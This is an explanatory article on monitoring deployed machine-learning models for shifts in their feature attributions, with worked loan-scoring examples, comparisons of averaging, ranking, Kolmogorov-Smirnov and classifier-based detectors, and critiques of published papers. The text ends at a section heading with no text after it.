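# Monitoring deployed models for shifts in their explanations

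## What does it mean to monitor a model's explanations?

Model monitoring is the practice of checking a deployed machine-learning model for signs that it no longer behaves as it did. It is needed because the conditions under which a model was tested rarely last. Measuring accuracy requires true outcomes, which often arrive late or never. Explanation monitoring is one way to work without them. For each prediction, software computes how much each input variable raised or lowered the result. The operator then compares these contributions with those from an earlier period that the operator trusts.

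A bank might use a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will default on a two-year loan. The bank finds out who repaid only when the loans fall due. Until then, it has application forms and scores, but no outcomes to check the scores against. It never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, as Mougan Navarro (2025) notes in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, so even the eventual outcomes cover a skewed sample.

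An *input shift* is a change in the distribution of the data the model receives. For example, the bank might start advertising at universities, which lowers the average age of its applicants. The relationship between variables can also change. Ages and incomes could each have the same distribution as last year, but with the high incomes now belonging to the young applicants. Checking one variable at a time would miss this kind of shift.

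A *prediction shift* is a change in the distribution of the model's outputs. For example, last year the model gave one applicant in ten a risk above 30%, and this year it gives one in six a risk that high. If the bank hasn't changed the model, a prediction shift can only come from an input shift, but many input shifts produce no prediction shift.

A *concept shift* is a change in the true relation between the inputs and the outcome. For example, after interest rates rise, people with the same incomes and debts as last year's applicants may default more often. Their applications and risk scores look the same as before, but the scores are now too low. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) defines all three types of shift formally and adds that in practice they tend to occur together and are hard to separate.

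### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

A feature is one input variable, such as income. A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for how much it raised or lowered one prediction. Most explanation monitors use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between an applicant's score and the average score.

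The calculation starts with nothing known about the applicant, so the best guess is the average prediction. Reveal the features one at a time, and note how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of a step depends on what came before it, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write it in this form:

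φⱼ = (1 / p!) · Σ [ v(B ∪ {j}) − v(B) ]

Here φⱼ is the attribution of feature j and p is the number of features. The sum runs over all p! orderings, B is the set of features that come before j in a given ordering, and v(B) is the expected prediction given only the values of the features in B.

Suppose the bank's model has two yes-or-no features, high debt and a recent job loss. It predicts a 5% risk for an applicant with neither, 15% for high debt alone, 25% for job loss alone and 55% for both. Half of all applicants have high debt, one in five has lost a job, and the two are independent. The average prediction is 16%.

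Now an applicant arrives with both. Someone who knows only about the debt expects 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 55 = 23%. Someone who knows only about the job expects 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 55 = 40%. There are two possible orders:

| Order of revealing | Credit to high debt | Credit to job loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt, then job | 23 − 16 = 7 | 55 − 23 = 32 |
| Job, then debt | 55 − 40 = 15 | 40 − 16 = 24 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 11 | 28 |

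So debt accounts for 11 percentage points and the job loss for 28. Together they make up the full 39-point difference between the average of 16 and this applicant's 55.

That is no accident. Shapley values always sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, a property that goes by the names efficiency and completeness. A second property is that a feature the model ignores gets an attribution of zero. Much of the case for explanation monitoring rests on these two. The first ties the attributions to the prediction, so a different score for an applicant means that at least one attribution differs too. The second promises silence when the only thing that changes is a column the model never uses. (The second one comes with a condition, below.)

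The amount of computation grows fast with the number of features. Twenty features have more than two quintillion orderings, and even after grouping them by subset, about a million cases remain for each prediction. A monitor has to explain thousands of predictions. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) made this practical for tabular data by introducing an algorithm called TreeExplainer. It computes exact Shapley values in a reasonable time for models made of decision trees, the most popular non-linear models for tables. TreeExplainer is part of SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values.

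LIME and integrated gradients are two other attribution methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients serve as the attributions. Integrated gradients, which is used for neural networks, adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one.

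These methods are not interchangeable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A monitor therefore has to use the same method and settings for both sets of explanations it compares, or it will report a shift caused by the operator's change of method or settings.

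### What stands in for an unknown feature

In the example above, "someone who knows only about the debt" had to average over the job status. Because real features correlate, there are two obvious ways to take this average, instead of the one there would be if the features were independent.

The *interventional* version fills in the missing features from their overall distribution, regardless of the known features. The *conditional* version (also called "observational") fills them in from their distribution among people who share the known features. Sarpong and Commey write that the two agree only when the features are mutually independent.

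A linear model shows how much they can differ. Suppose the risk score rises by 4 points for each standard deviation of debt and does not depend on how many credit cards an applicant has. The correlation between debt and number of cards is 0.5. An applicant is two standard deviations above average on both, so their score is 8 points above average.

The interventional attribution for a linear model is the coefficient times the distance from the mean, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which gives 8 points to debt and none to cards. The conditional version depends on the order in which we learn the features. Learning the number of cards first adds 4 points, because someone with that many cards probably has about one standard deviation of extra debt. Learning it after the debt adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives 6 points to debt and 2 to cards, even though the model doesn't use cards.

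Chen and colleagues found the same thing in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. Conditional attributions gave body mass index some importance anyway, because it correlates with the features the model uses.

They describe interventional values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data," and argue that neither version is right in general. In a test on loans from the site LendingClub, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set the top ones to their average values, one after another. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more than following the conditional one, because it never meant changing a feature the model ignores. In a second test, they simulated a drug response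 that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of those 40.

A monitor is supposed to reveal changes in how the model decides, which seems to favour the interventional version. That version feeds the model impossible cases, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job, and the model's outputs for them may be meaningless. But the conditional version has a problem that matters more for monitoring. If the correlation between debt and cards drops to zero next year and the software re-estimates it from the new data, the same applicant, with the same score from the same model, gets attributions of 8 and 0 instead of 6 and 2. Whether that change is a useful warning or an artefact depends on what the operator wanted to know.

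Mougan Navarro states that the second property, the guarantee of zero for ignored features, also holds only for the interventional version. The 2025 paper by Mougan and colleagues relies on this guarantee but gives the conditional formula. The conflict is less serious for tree models, because TreeExplainer by default approximates the conditional expectation by walking down the trees. A feature that no tree splits on does not affect this walk, so it still gets zero.

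### New data, or a new model?

An attribution depends on both the model and the input. A difference between last year's explanations and this year's can therefore come from a change in either, and the literature does not always distinguish these causes.

In the first situation, the model is fixed and the data are new. The bank runs the model on this year's applicants and compares their attributions with those of the *reference data*, the trusted data from before. The comparison does not require true outcomes. *Explanation shift* is formally defined for this situation as a difference between the distribution of attributions on the new data and the distribution on the reference data.

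In the second situation, the data are the same but the model has changed. Suppose the old model weighs debt three times as heavily as age, and retraining swaps the weights. If the two features are independent and have the same spread, both models produce the same distribution of scores on the same applicants, but the attributions immediately show that debt and age have swapped importance.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper with the same main title, used an example of this second kind to illustrate concept shift. The second model in the example learned from the new outcomes, so the comparison requires the labels whose absence made the problem difficult. The example therefore does not show that explanations can expose, without labels, a concept shift that does not appear in the inputs or predictions. The 2025 paper states that a fixed model's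 explanations cannot indicate a concept shift and that the two-model comparison is for cases where labels exist.

*Attribution drift* is a change in some per-feature summary of the attributions, such as their average size or the ranking of the features. It is a coarser measure than explanation shift because the summary can stay the same while the attributions change. For example, if debt moves every applicant's score by 5 points one year, then moves half of the scores by 10 points and the other half not at all the next year, the average size is 5 points in both years. That summary shows no drift even though the explanations have shifted.

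The most common measure of a shift's size is the AUC. For the loan model, the AUC is the chance that a random defaulter gets a higher risk score than a random repayer. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A monitor can also compute the AUC of a second classifier, trained to tell new explanations from reference explanations. If that AUC is no higher than 0.5, the classifier has found no difference between them.

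Mougan and colleagues used this to check whether the choice between interventional and conditional values affects a monitor. On four prediction tasks from US census data, with California in 2014 as the reference and Puerto Rico in 2018 as the new data, the two versions gave AUCs that agreed to about a millionth (0.736438 against 0.736439 for income). This agreement is only weak reassurance, and it provides little evidence about tree models, because both the model and the detecting classifier were linear. For a linear model, the conditional attributions that Chen and colleagues derive are linear functions of the inputs, so a linear classifier can draw much the same boundary from either version.

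### Where the idea came from

The first monitors of this kind explained the model's errors. Lundberg and colleagues (preprint 2019, journal version 2020) computed Shapley values for the *loss*, which measures how wrong each prediction was, and plotted them for each feature over time. They simulated a deployment on 147,000 hospital procedures, using a model that predicted how long each would take. They trained it on the first year of data and ran it on the next three.

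Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate an ordinary software bug. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the plot for room 6 clearly showed when it began. The plots also revealed a fault that nobody had planted, in which a temporary configuration problem in the medical records system had corrupted the anaesthesia feature.

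Explaining the loss requires knowing the outcome. A hospital knows how long an operation took by the end of the day, but the bank would have to wait two years for its outcomes. Explaining the prediction instead removes this requirement, and Google was already doing something like this in production in 2019. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes an alert that year that one feature of a large recommendation model had lost importance.

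Cloud providers later began selling tools for this kind of monitoring. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* distinguishes skew, where a feature's attribution in production differs from its attribution in the training data, from drift, where its attribution in production changes over time. Amazon has a similar tool, and AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* uses the term "attribution drift". AWS closed the monitoring service to new customers in July 2026.

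These tools track one summary number per feature. The 2022 paper by Mougan and colleagues moved to whole distributions and claimed that explanation shift could be a better indicator of falling predictive performance than shifts in the inputs or the predictions. The 2025 version drops that claim. It presents explanation shift as a sign that new data interact differently with the model, and lists among its limitations that the method cannot predict how much performance will degrade.

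## How does an explanation monitor work, step by step?

The cloud tools and the monitor that Mougan and colleagues built differ mainly in how they compare explanations. The steps around the comparison are much the same. For the bank they would be:

1. Before launch, set aside a few thousand past applications that the model did not see in training. These are the reference data.
2. Compute attributions for them and store the results.
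3. After launch, collect a window of new applications, such as one month's worth.
4. Compute attributions for the new applications with the same model, method and settings.
5. Compare the two sets of attributions, and send an alert if the difference passes a threshold.

Step 1 leaves out the training data because a model often fits its training cases more closely than others and tends to give them more extreme scores. More extreme scores mean larger attributions, so the monitor could report a shift on the first day. Mougan and colleagues use held-out data for this reason. Amazon's tool compares live data with the training data, which is riskier if the model overfits.

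*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon runs these steps at scale. The service writes the model's inputs and outputs to disk, uploads them to storage in hourly folders and analyses them separately from the live model. Collecting the data changed processor and memory use by less than 1%. The service doesn't need to keep every case for simple statistics. To track an average, it stores a count and a sum for each hour and adds them up for longer periods. The same method works for a feature's average attribution, but the classifier described below needs individual attributions, so the operator has to store all of them or a sample.

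### Choices that change the result

The software needs a substitute for the features it has not yet revealed. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, list three common options. The software can use a fixed baseline value for each feature, or it can take the missing values from the rows of a *background dataset* and average over the rows. For tree models, it can also use the number of training cases that went down each branch.

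If the operator uses a background dataset, that dataset has to stay the same over time. Suppose again that the risk score rises by 4 points for each standard deviation of debt, and that this year's applicants have one standard deviation more debt than last year's. With last year's applicants as the background, the average attribution of debt rises from 0 to 4 points. If the operator changes the background to this year's applicants, the average is 0 again and the distribution looks exactly as it did last year, because the new background subtracts the shift that the monitor was supposed to find.

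This mistake also appears in the literature. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which two features of a linear model rise by the same amount, and they conclude that the distribution of attributions changes. But their formula for the new attributions subtracts the new mean. Under that formula, the old and new distributions are identical. The example works if the old mean stays in place. (Branch counts avoid the problem, because they come from training and stay fixed for as long as the model does.)

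The next choice is which class to explain, because a model with several possible outputs has a separate set of attributions for each one. Taly and Sato recommend explaining the class that the model chose, but if one class matters most to whoever uses the predictions, they consider it reasonable to explain that class every time. For the bank, that class would be default. If the monitor switched between classes, two applicants with nearly the same application and scores of 49% and 51% could have attributions with opposite signs, because whatever raises the probability of default lowers the probability of repayment by the same amount.

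The length of the window is a compromise. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023) explain in *iSAGE* that a long window can contain outdated cases, while a short one gives noisy estimates. If an error in the application form starts on the 21st, two-thirds of the applications in a monthly window predate it. A weekly window would mix in fewer of these earlier applications, but it would have about a quarter of the cases.

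Both cloud tools also let the operator choose what share of the traffic to analyse. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so analysing a quarter of the applications doubles the noise. Averages for small groups are the noisiest, because a 1% sample of 50,000 applications will contain about two members of a group of 200.

*Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026), for example, groups transactions by calendar month and explains a sample of at most 2,000 from each. If a subset such as true frauds has fewer cases than that, it uses them all. It compares each month with the previous month and with the first month. The comparison with the first month can reveal slow drift that is small from month to month but large over two years. The study also rescales each month's average attributions to sum to one, which hides any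 rise or fall that all features share.

### What the attributions cost to compute

TreeExplainer made exact Shapley values practical for tree-based models. Nadel and Wettenstein note that computing them exactly for neural networks is #P-hard, which puts it among counting problems with no known efficient method. Software therefore has to approximate the values for neural networks.

Even for trees, explanations can be slow to compute with a large background dataset. The usual SHAP package compares every case it explains with every background row, so 100,000 of each makes ten billion pairs. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) estimates that this takes several days on a public dataset of card fraud, even with shallow trees. Operators can save time by using a small random sample of background rows, as long as they use the same sample for both sets of explanations.

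Newer algorithms need no such sample, because their running time grows with the sum of the two numbers instead of the product. Nadel and Wettenstein explained 3 million rows with 127 features against 5 million background rows in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The best earlier method took 44 minutes. *WOODELF-HD* extends the approach to deep trees, with speed-ups of 33 times at depth 12 and 162 times at depth 15. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports a sixfold speed-up over the standard tree algorithm on a large model of census incomes. Computing time is therefore no longer a good reason to explain only a small share of the traffic, at least for tree models.

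For other models, the software usually averages over a random sample of feature orderings, which adds noise unrelated to the data. Suppose the operator uses 1,000 orderings per case for the reference data but only 100 for the new data, to save money. The sampling noise in the new attributions is then about three times as large, and a sensitive comparison will report a shift caused entirely by the settings.

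LIME has the same problem because it perturbs each input at random. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, left it out of their monitoring framework because they could not have told whether a change came from the random perturbations or from the data. LIME is also much slower than SHAP on tree models. Mougan and colleagues timed both and chose SHAP.

### Comparing averages

Google's tool makes the simplest comparison. For each feature, it averages the absolute values of the attributions (ignoring whether they are positive or negative) over the window. It sends an alert if a feature's average has changed by more than that feature's threshold.

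Taly and Sato considered finer comparisons, including the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test described below, but preferred the average because it is in the same units as the prediction. If the average for debt rises from 5 to 8, debt now moves the typical score by 3 points more. Attributions can also be added together, so the bank could monitor each applicant's total attribution for income, savings and debt as one "finances" feature, though opposite changes within the group may then cancel out.

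A monitor that ignores the sign of attributions can miss a change in how a feature affects the scores. Suppose debt raised half of the scores by 5 points last year and lowered the other half by 5, and this year it raises all of them by 5. If nothing else has changed, the average predicted risk has gone up by 5 points. But the average absolute attribution is 5 in both years, so the monitor sends no alert.

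### Comparing rankings

Amazon's tool compares the order of the features. It ranks them by their overall attribution in the training data and in the live data, then measures how well the first ranking has survived. Nigenda and colleagues wanted the score to react more strongly when the feature that loses its place was important in training. They chose *normalized discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG), which is better known as a way to grade search results:

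DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / iDCG

Here f′ᵢ is the feature in place i of the live ranking, and a(f′ᵢ) is that feature's attribution in training. The divisor is 1 for first place, about 1.58 for second and 2 for third, so an important feature adds less to the sum if it has slipped down the ranking. The ideal value, iDCG, is the same sum with the features in their training order. An NDCG of 1 means the order has not changed, and the tool sends an alert when NDCG falls below 0.90.

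AWS illustrates this with a hypothetical college admissions model. In training, the attributions are 0.70 for the SAT score, 0.50 for the grade point average (GPA) and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data, they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, so the order has reversed.

iDCG = 0.70/1 + 0.50/1.58 + 0.05/2 = 1.04

DCG = 0.05/1 + 0.50/1.58 + 0.70/2 = 0.72

The NDCG is 0.69, and the tool sends an alert. The same training attributions with other live values give less reassuring results:

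| What happened | Live SAT score | Live GPA | Live class rank | NDCG | Alert? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full reversal | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.69 | Yes |
| GPA and class rank swap | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.94 | No |
| SAT score and GPA swap | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.93 | No |
| Everything times ten | 7.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | No |

The changes in the second and third rows are not enough to trigger an alert. In the second, the model has almost stopped using grades and relies instead on class rank, which barely mattered before. In the third, the feature that was most important no longer ranks first.

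The last row gets a perfect score because the formula uses only the order of the live attributions. This is a serious gap, since if every attribution is ten times as large, so is their sum, and every prediction is ten times as far from the average. Google's comparison would show this change immediately.

NDCG also has a minimum above zero, which it reaches when the ranking is fully reversed. The minimum is 0.69 for this model, but it depends on the training attributions. If they are all equal, the NDCG is always 1. A fixed threshold of 0.90 is therefore strict for some models, while for others the NDCG can never fall that low.

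Zafar and colleagues use two other ranking measures. One is the overlap between the top features before and after, meaning the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. The other is the share of places in the ranking that the same feature still holds. The user chooses the thresholds. Neither measure accounts for how much each feature mattered. In the admissions example, a full reversal leaves GPA in second place, and a swap of GPA and class rank leaves the SAT score in first. In both cases, the share of unchanged places and the overlap of the top two features are each one-third.

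### Comparing distributions, one feature at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses every attribution instead of an average. For each value, it computes the share of reference attributions at or below that value and the same share for the new attributions. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In the example where debt lowered half of the scores last year and now raises all of them, half of the reference attributions are at −5 and none of the new ones are, so the gap is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

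The test converts the gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two distributions are the same. With 1,000 cases on each side, chance produces a gap above 0.06 about one time in twenty. With 50,000 on each side, as in the synthetic experiments of Mougan and colleagues, the gap exceeded one time in twenty is below 0.01. A busy service will therefore get a tiny p-value for a difference too small to matter, so the operator should also look at the size of the gap.

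Because the test checks one feature at a time, it cannot detect a change in the relationship between different features' attributions. Suppose debt and income each raise the score for half of the applicants and lower it for the other half. Last year, the two features mostly raised the scores of different applicants, so their effects offset each other. This year, they mostly raise the scores of the same applicants, who now get very high scores. Each feature's attributions still have the same distribution as before.

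### Training a classifier to find the difference

A *classifier two-sample test* can compare two sets of data on all their features together. It relies on the principle that no classifier can learn to tell the sets apart if they come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes five steps. The first is to label the cases from one set 0 and those from the other 1. The second is to shuffle the cases and split them into a training part and a test part. The third is to train a classifier on the training part to predict the labels, and the fourth is to measure its accuracy on the test part. The last is to calculate how likely such an accuracy would be by chance.

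When the sets are the same size, the last step is like counting heads in a series of coin tosses. A classifier that only guesses will get more than 52.6% of 1,000 test cases right about one time in twenty.

Cases used for training can't be used for testing, and the test needs enough of both. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, the test will detect the difference about 94% of the time with 1,000 test cases, but only 41% of the time with 200, according to a formula that Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive. A more flexible classifier might reach a higher accuracy, but only with more training cases.

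The Explanation Shift Detector of Mougan and colleagues is this test applied to attributions. Each case is one row of numbers, with one attribution per feature:

1. Compute attributions for the held-out reference data and label them 0.
2. Compute attributions for the new data and label them 1.
3. Train a classifier, the detector, on part of the combined data.
4. Compute the detector's AUC on the rest.
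5. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, inspect the detector to see which features it relies on.

The advantage of AUC over accuracy is that 0.5 means guessing even when one set is much larger than the other. The monitor trains a new detector for each window and leaves the original model unchanged.

For the fifth step, Mougan and colleagues mostly use logistic regression as the detector, because it has one coefficient per feature. A large positive coefficient for debt means a high attribution for debt marks an application as new. Single coefficients are noisy, so the researchers draw 1,000 random samples from the reference data and 1,000 from the new data, collect the detector's coefficients for each, and measure the distance between the two sets. The features with the greatest distance are worth investigating first.

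Logistic regression responds only to differences in the *average* attribution, a limitation that their paper does not discuss. If each feature has the same average in both sets, the best-fitting coefficients are all zero, whatever else has changed. In the earlier example, debt raises every score by 5 points one year and only half of them, by 10 points, the next. The average does not change, so a detector that uses logistic regression finds nothing. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds a gap of 0.5, and a small decision tree could separate the two years perfectly. If the operator picks the wrong classifier, the most elaborate of the four comparisons can therefore miss a change that a simpler one catches.

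The choice of model and detector also affects the AUC. Mougan and colleagues tried 42 combinations on the same kind of shift in census data, and the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.625. An AUC from one set-up therefore can't serve as a threshold for another. The AUC rose as the detector became more complex, then levelled off.

The Python package skshift implements the method in a few lines of code. The user supplies a trained model, a classifier to act as the detector, some reference data and some new data. In the documentation's example, a boosted-tree model and a logistic regression detector give an AUC of 0.74 on synthetic data with five features. The example computes this AUC partly on reference cases also used to fit the detector. That makes little difference with five features and a simple detector, but a flexible detector could memorise those cases and report a shift that isn't there. The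 documentation also treats any AUC above 0.5 as a sign of change, although two identical distributions will give a value slightly above 0.5 about half the time. Users need their own held-out cases and a higher threshold.

### Models that keep learning

The models discussed so far were fixed, but some update themselves with every new labelled case, as in a *data stream*, and a monitor can follow their explanations as they change. Demšar, Bosnić and Kononenko built an early version in *Visualization and Concept Drift Detection Using Explanations of Incremental Models* (2014). They explain the whole model at regular intervals and measure the angle between the new list of attributions and the earlier ones. If the average difference rises significantly, they rebuild the model from recent cases. The angle does not depend on the size of the attributions, so multiplying them all by ten would go unnoticed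 here too. Frequent explanations take a lot of computation and infrequent ones delay the alarm, and Demšar and colleagues concluded that the method was not yet a viable alternative to existing detectors. In *Detecting concept drift in data streams using model explanation* (2018), Demšar and Bosnić track the size of the changes in the explanations and report better results than the baseline methods.

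Other work removes the need for fixed intervals. Muschalik and colleagues update a running estimate of each feature's importance with every case:

new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · contribution in this case

A feature's contribution is how much it reduces the model's error when the software reveals the features in one random order. The number α controls how quickly older cases lose weight. At α = 0.01, a case from 100 steps ago has 37% of the weight of the latest one. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022) applies a similar method to a simpler measure, which is how much worse the model performs after the software shuffles one feature's values.

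Both methods measure errors, so they need true outcomes, but the update rule itself doesn't. If the bank applied the rule to the absolute attributions of each new prediction, it would get a running version of Google's average without choosing a window or storing past applications. The bank would still have to choose α, which involves the same compromise between stale and noisy estimates as choosing a window length.

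## Which shifts can explanations reveal, and which can they never reveal?

As long as the model and the background data stay fixed, an applicant's attributions depend only on the application form, so two identical forms submitted a year apart get identical attributions. An explanation monitor can therefore detect only changes in the forms, however sophisticated its comparison of the two years.

*Total variation*, a distance between two distributions, is a convenient way to measure this ceiling. Take any yes-or-no question about a case, such as whether the applicant's debt exceeds $20,000, and compare the share of yes answers last year and this year. Total variation is the largest gap that any such question can produce:

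TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

P and Q are the two distributions, A is the set of cases where the answer is yes, and the maximum is over all possible sets A. The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Any question about attributions is also a question about application forms. "Does debt add more than 5 points to the score?" picks out a certain set of forms, and the share of yes answers is the share of applicants who handed in one of those forms. So no question about attributions can produce a larger gap than the best question about the forms themselves. The same reasoning applies one step further on, because the prediction is the sum of the attributions plus a constant:

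TV(inputs) ≥ TV(explanations) ≥ TV(predictions)

Explanations can shift only if the inputs have shifted, and they must shift if the predictions have. Mougan and colleagues prove a version of the second claim for single cases, showing that two cases with different predictions must differ in at least one attribution. A monitor compares whole distributions, so it needs the inequality above.

The ordering also limits the classifier two-sample test. With equal numbers of old and new cases, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of 1/2 + TV/2, so its accuracy is 55% when the distance is 0.1. An ideal classifier that sees the forms is therefore at least as accurate as one that sees only the attributions. If an explanation monitor beats an input monitor in an experiment, it must be because real tests on limited data fall short of the ideal.

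### Why throwing information away can help

Tests on every input column often miss shifts that tests on only the columns the model uses would detect. Suppose the bank's form has 100 columns, the model uses only two of them, including debt, and average debt has risen by a fifth of a standard deviation. The bank has 500 applications from each year. If it tests every column separately and wants to keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5%, it has to require much stronger evidence from each column than if it tested only two. It will detect the rise in debt less than 40% of the time with 100 tests, compared with more than 80% of the time with two.

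Attributions reduce the 100 tests to two because the 98 unused columns always get an attribution of zero. The bank could get the same benefit more simply by deleting those columns from its input monitor. But attributions also discard differences within a column. If a tree model treats all incomes above $100,000 alike, a rise from $150,000 to $200,000 among the richest applicants does not change the attributions. An earlier version of the paper by Mougan and colleagues cites work by Rabanser and colleagues on a more general form of testing with attributions, which reduces the number of dimensions before running the test.

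### When the ordering breaks down

The argument holds only if the software turns forms into attributions the same way both times, which it doesn't do if it recomputes the background on the new data. Recomputing can hide a shift, as in the earlier example where the new mean cancelled the rise in debt, but it can also exaggerate one.

For example, suppose high debt adds 10 points to the score, and half of last year's applicants had high debt. The attribution for debt was then +5 for applicants with high debt and −5 for the others. This year, 55% have high debt. With a fixed background, the attributions are still +5 and −5, and the total variation between the two years is 0.05, the same as for the inputs. With a background recomputed from this year's applicants, the attributions become +4.5 and −5.5. Neither value occurred last year, so the total variation is 1. A small decision tree could use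 the attributions to tell the two years apart perfectly, although the share of applicants with high debt rose by only five percentage points.

Sampling is less of a problem. If the settings are the same in both years, random errors add noise to the comparison but don't create a difference between identical populations. The ordering can fail if the settings differ, or if the software estimates each feature separately, so that the attributions don't add up exactly to the prediction.

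With conditional attributions, noise can also depend on the data. Chen and colleagues simulated three features and estimated the attributions for the same case 20 times. Every run gave the same numbers when the features were independent, but the runs differed when the features were correlated. Stronger correlations required more samples to give stable estimates. So if the software re-estimates the correlations each year, a rise in correlation can also make the attributions noisier.

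### Six shifts compared

The table below assumes a fixed background, interventional attributions and enough data to find any real difference. "Separately" means testing one column at a time, and "jointly" means testing all columns together.

| What changes | Inputs, separately | Inputs, jointly | Attributions, separately | Attributions, jointly | Predictions | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
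| A harmless feature the model ignores | Visible | Visible | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Unchanged |
| Two features swap ranges, model x₁ + x₂ | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Hidden | Unchanged |
| Correlation rises, model x₁ · x₂ | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Unchanged |
| Correlation rises, model x₁ + x₂ | Hidden | Visible | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Unchanged |
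| A feature the model wrongly ignores | Visible | Visible | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Collapses |
| The true relation to the outcome | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Falls |

**An ignored feature.** Mougan and colleagues generated three independent normal variables and a target equal to X₁ · X₂ plus noise, so X₃ was useless for prediction. They then raised X₃ by one standard deviation in the new data. A test on the inputs detected the change, but tests on the explanations and predictions did not. An input monitor would therefore have raised a false alarm, since the change does no harm. An explanation monitor would have avoided this, but so would a prediction monitor, which takes much less computation to run.

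**Swapped ranges.** Explanations have a real advantage over predictions when changes cancel out. In another example by Mougan and colleagues, the model is f = x₁ + x₂. At first X₁ is uniform between 0 and 1 and X₂ is uniform between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges swap. With the old averages as the background, the attributions are

S₁ = x₁ − 0.5 and S₂ = x₂ − 1.5

S₁ and S₂ both averaged zero before the shift. Now S₁ averages +1 and S₂ averages −1, but the distribution of the predictions is unchanged. The paper describes that distribution as uniform between 1 and 3. It is actually triangular with a peak at 2, because each prediction is the sum of two independent uniform variables of equal width, but the conclusion still holds.

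Taly and Sato would count this as a false positive, because the attribution drifts cancel out in the prediction. Mougan and colleagues say an explanation monitor should detect it. I agree with Mougan and colleagues for a case like the bank's, where last year's risky applicants might have been deep in debt and this year's might have lost their jobs. The spread of scores is the same, but the bank's evidence that the scores are accurate comes from a different kind of borrower. An input monitor would also detect the shift, since the old and new ranges don't overlap.

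The example depends on a linear model. A tree model trained on the old data has no splits above 1 for X₁ or below 1 for X₂, so it would predict about 2 for every new case, and a prediction monitor would detect the shift immediately. Mougan and colleagues say their synthetic experiments use boosted trees, but they report unchanged predictions here, which fits a linear model better.

**A rise in correlation.** Now let the model be f = x₁ · x₂, where both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and are independent in the reference data. Someone who knows only x₁ expects x₁ times the average of x₂, which is 0. Someone who knows only x₂ also expects 0. Whichever feature comes second in the order therefore gets the full credit, and averaging over the two orders gives

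S₁ = S₂ = x₁ · x₂ / 2

If the correlation rises to 0.2, the average of x₁ · x₂ rises from 0 to 0.2 and each average attribution rises from 0 to 0.1, while each feature's own distribution stays the same. With 50,000 cases in each sample, Mougan and colleagues got p-values of 0.33 and 0.60 for the two inputs and below 10⁻¹⁴⁰ for the two attributions.

In this result, the attributions improve only on tests that check one input at a time. Each attribution is half the prediction, so any test that finds the shift in the attributions would find it equally well in the predictions. Testing the correlation directly would also work, because in a sample of 50,000, a correlation of 0.2 is about 45 standard errors from zero.

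**The same rise with a linear model.** If the model is f = x₁ + x₂, even that advantage disappears. The interventional attribution of x₁ is x₁ minus its old average, whatever the value of x₂. If the distribution of x₁ hasn't changed, neither has the distribution of its attribution, so testing the attributions one at a time detects no shift. Taly and Sato list this among the method's false negatives. The variance of the predictions, however, rises from 2 to 2.4, so a per-feature explanation monitor can miss a shift that a simple prediction monitor catches. This doesn't contradict the ordering, which concerns the joint distribution of the attributions.

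Mougan and colleagues seem to show the opposite in their Example 4.1, where a new correlation changes the attributions of a linear model. They get this result by using conditional attributions and the *new* correlation. For a model a · x₁ + b · x₂ with standardised features and correlation ρ, the calculation gives

S₁ = a · x₁ + ρ · (b · x₁ − a · x₂) / 2

(The paper's intermediate formulas omit some terms.) The second term appears only because the software re-estimated the correlation, as in the earlier example of debt and credit cards. If the software had kept the old correlation of 0, the attribution would still be a · x₁.

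### A dangerous silence

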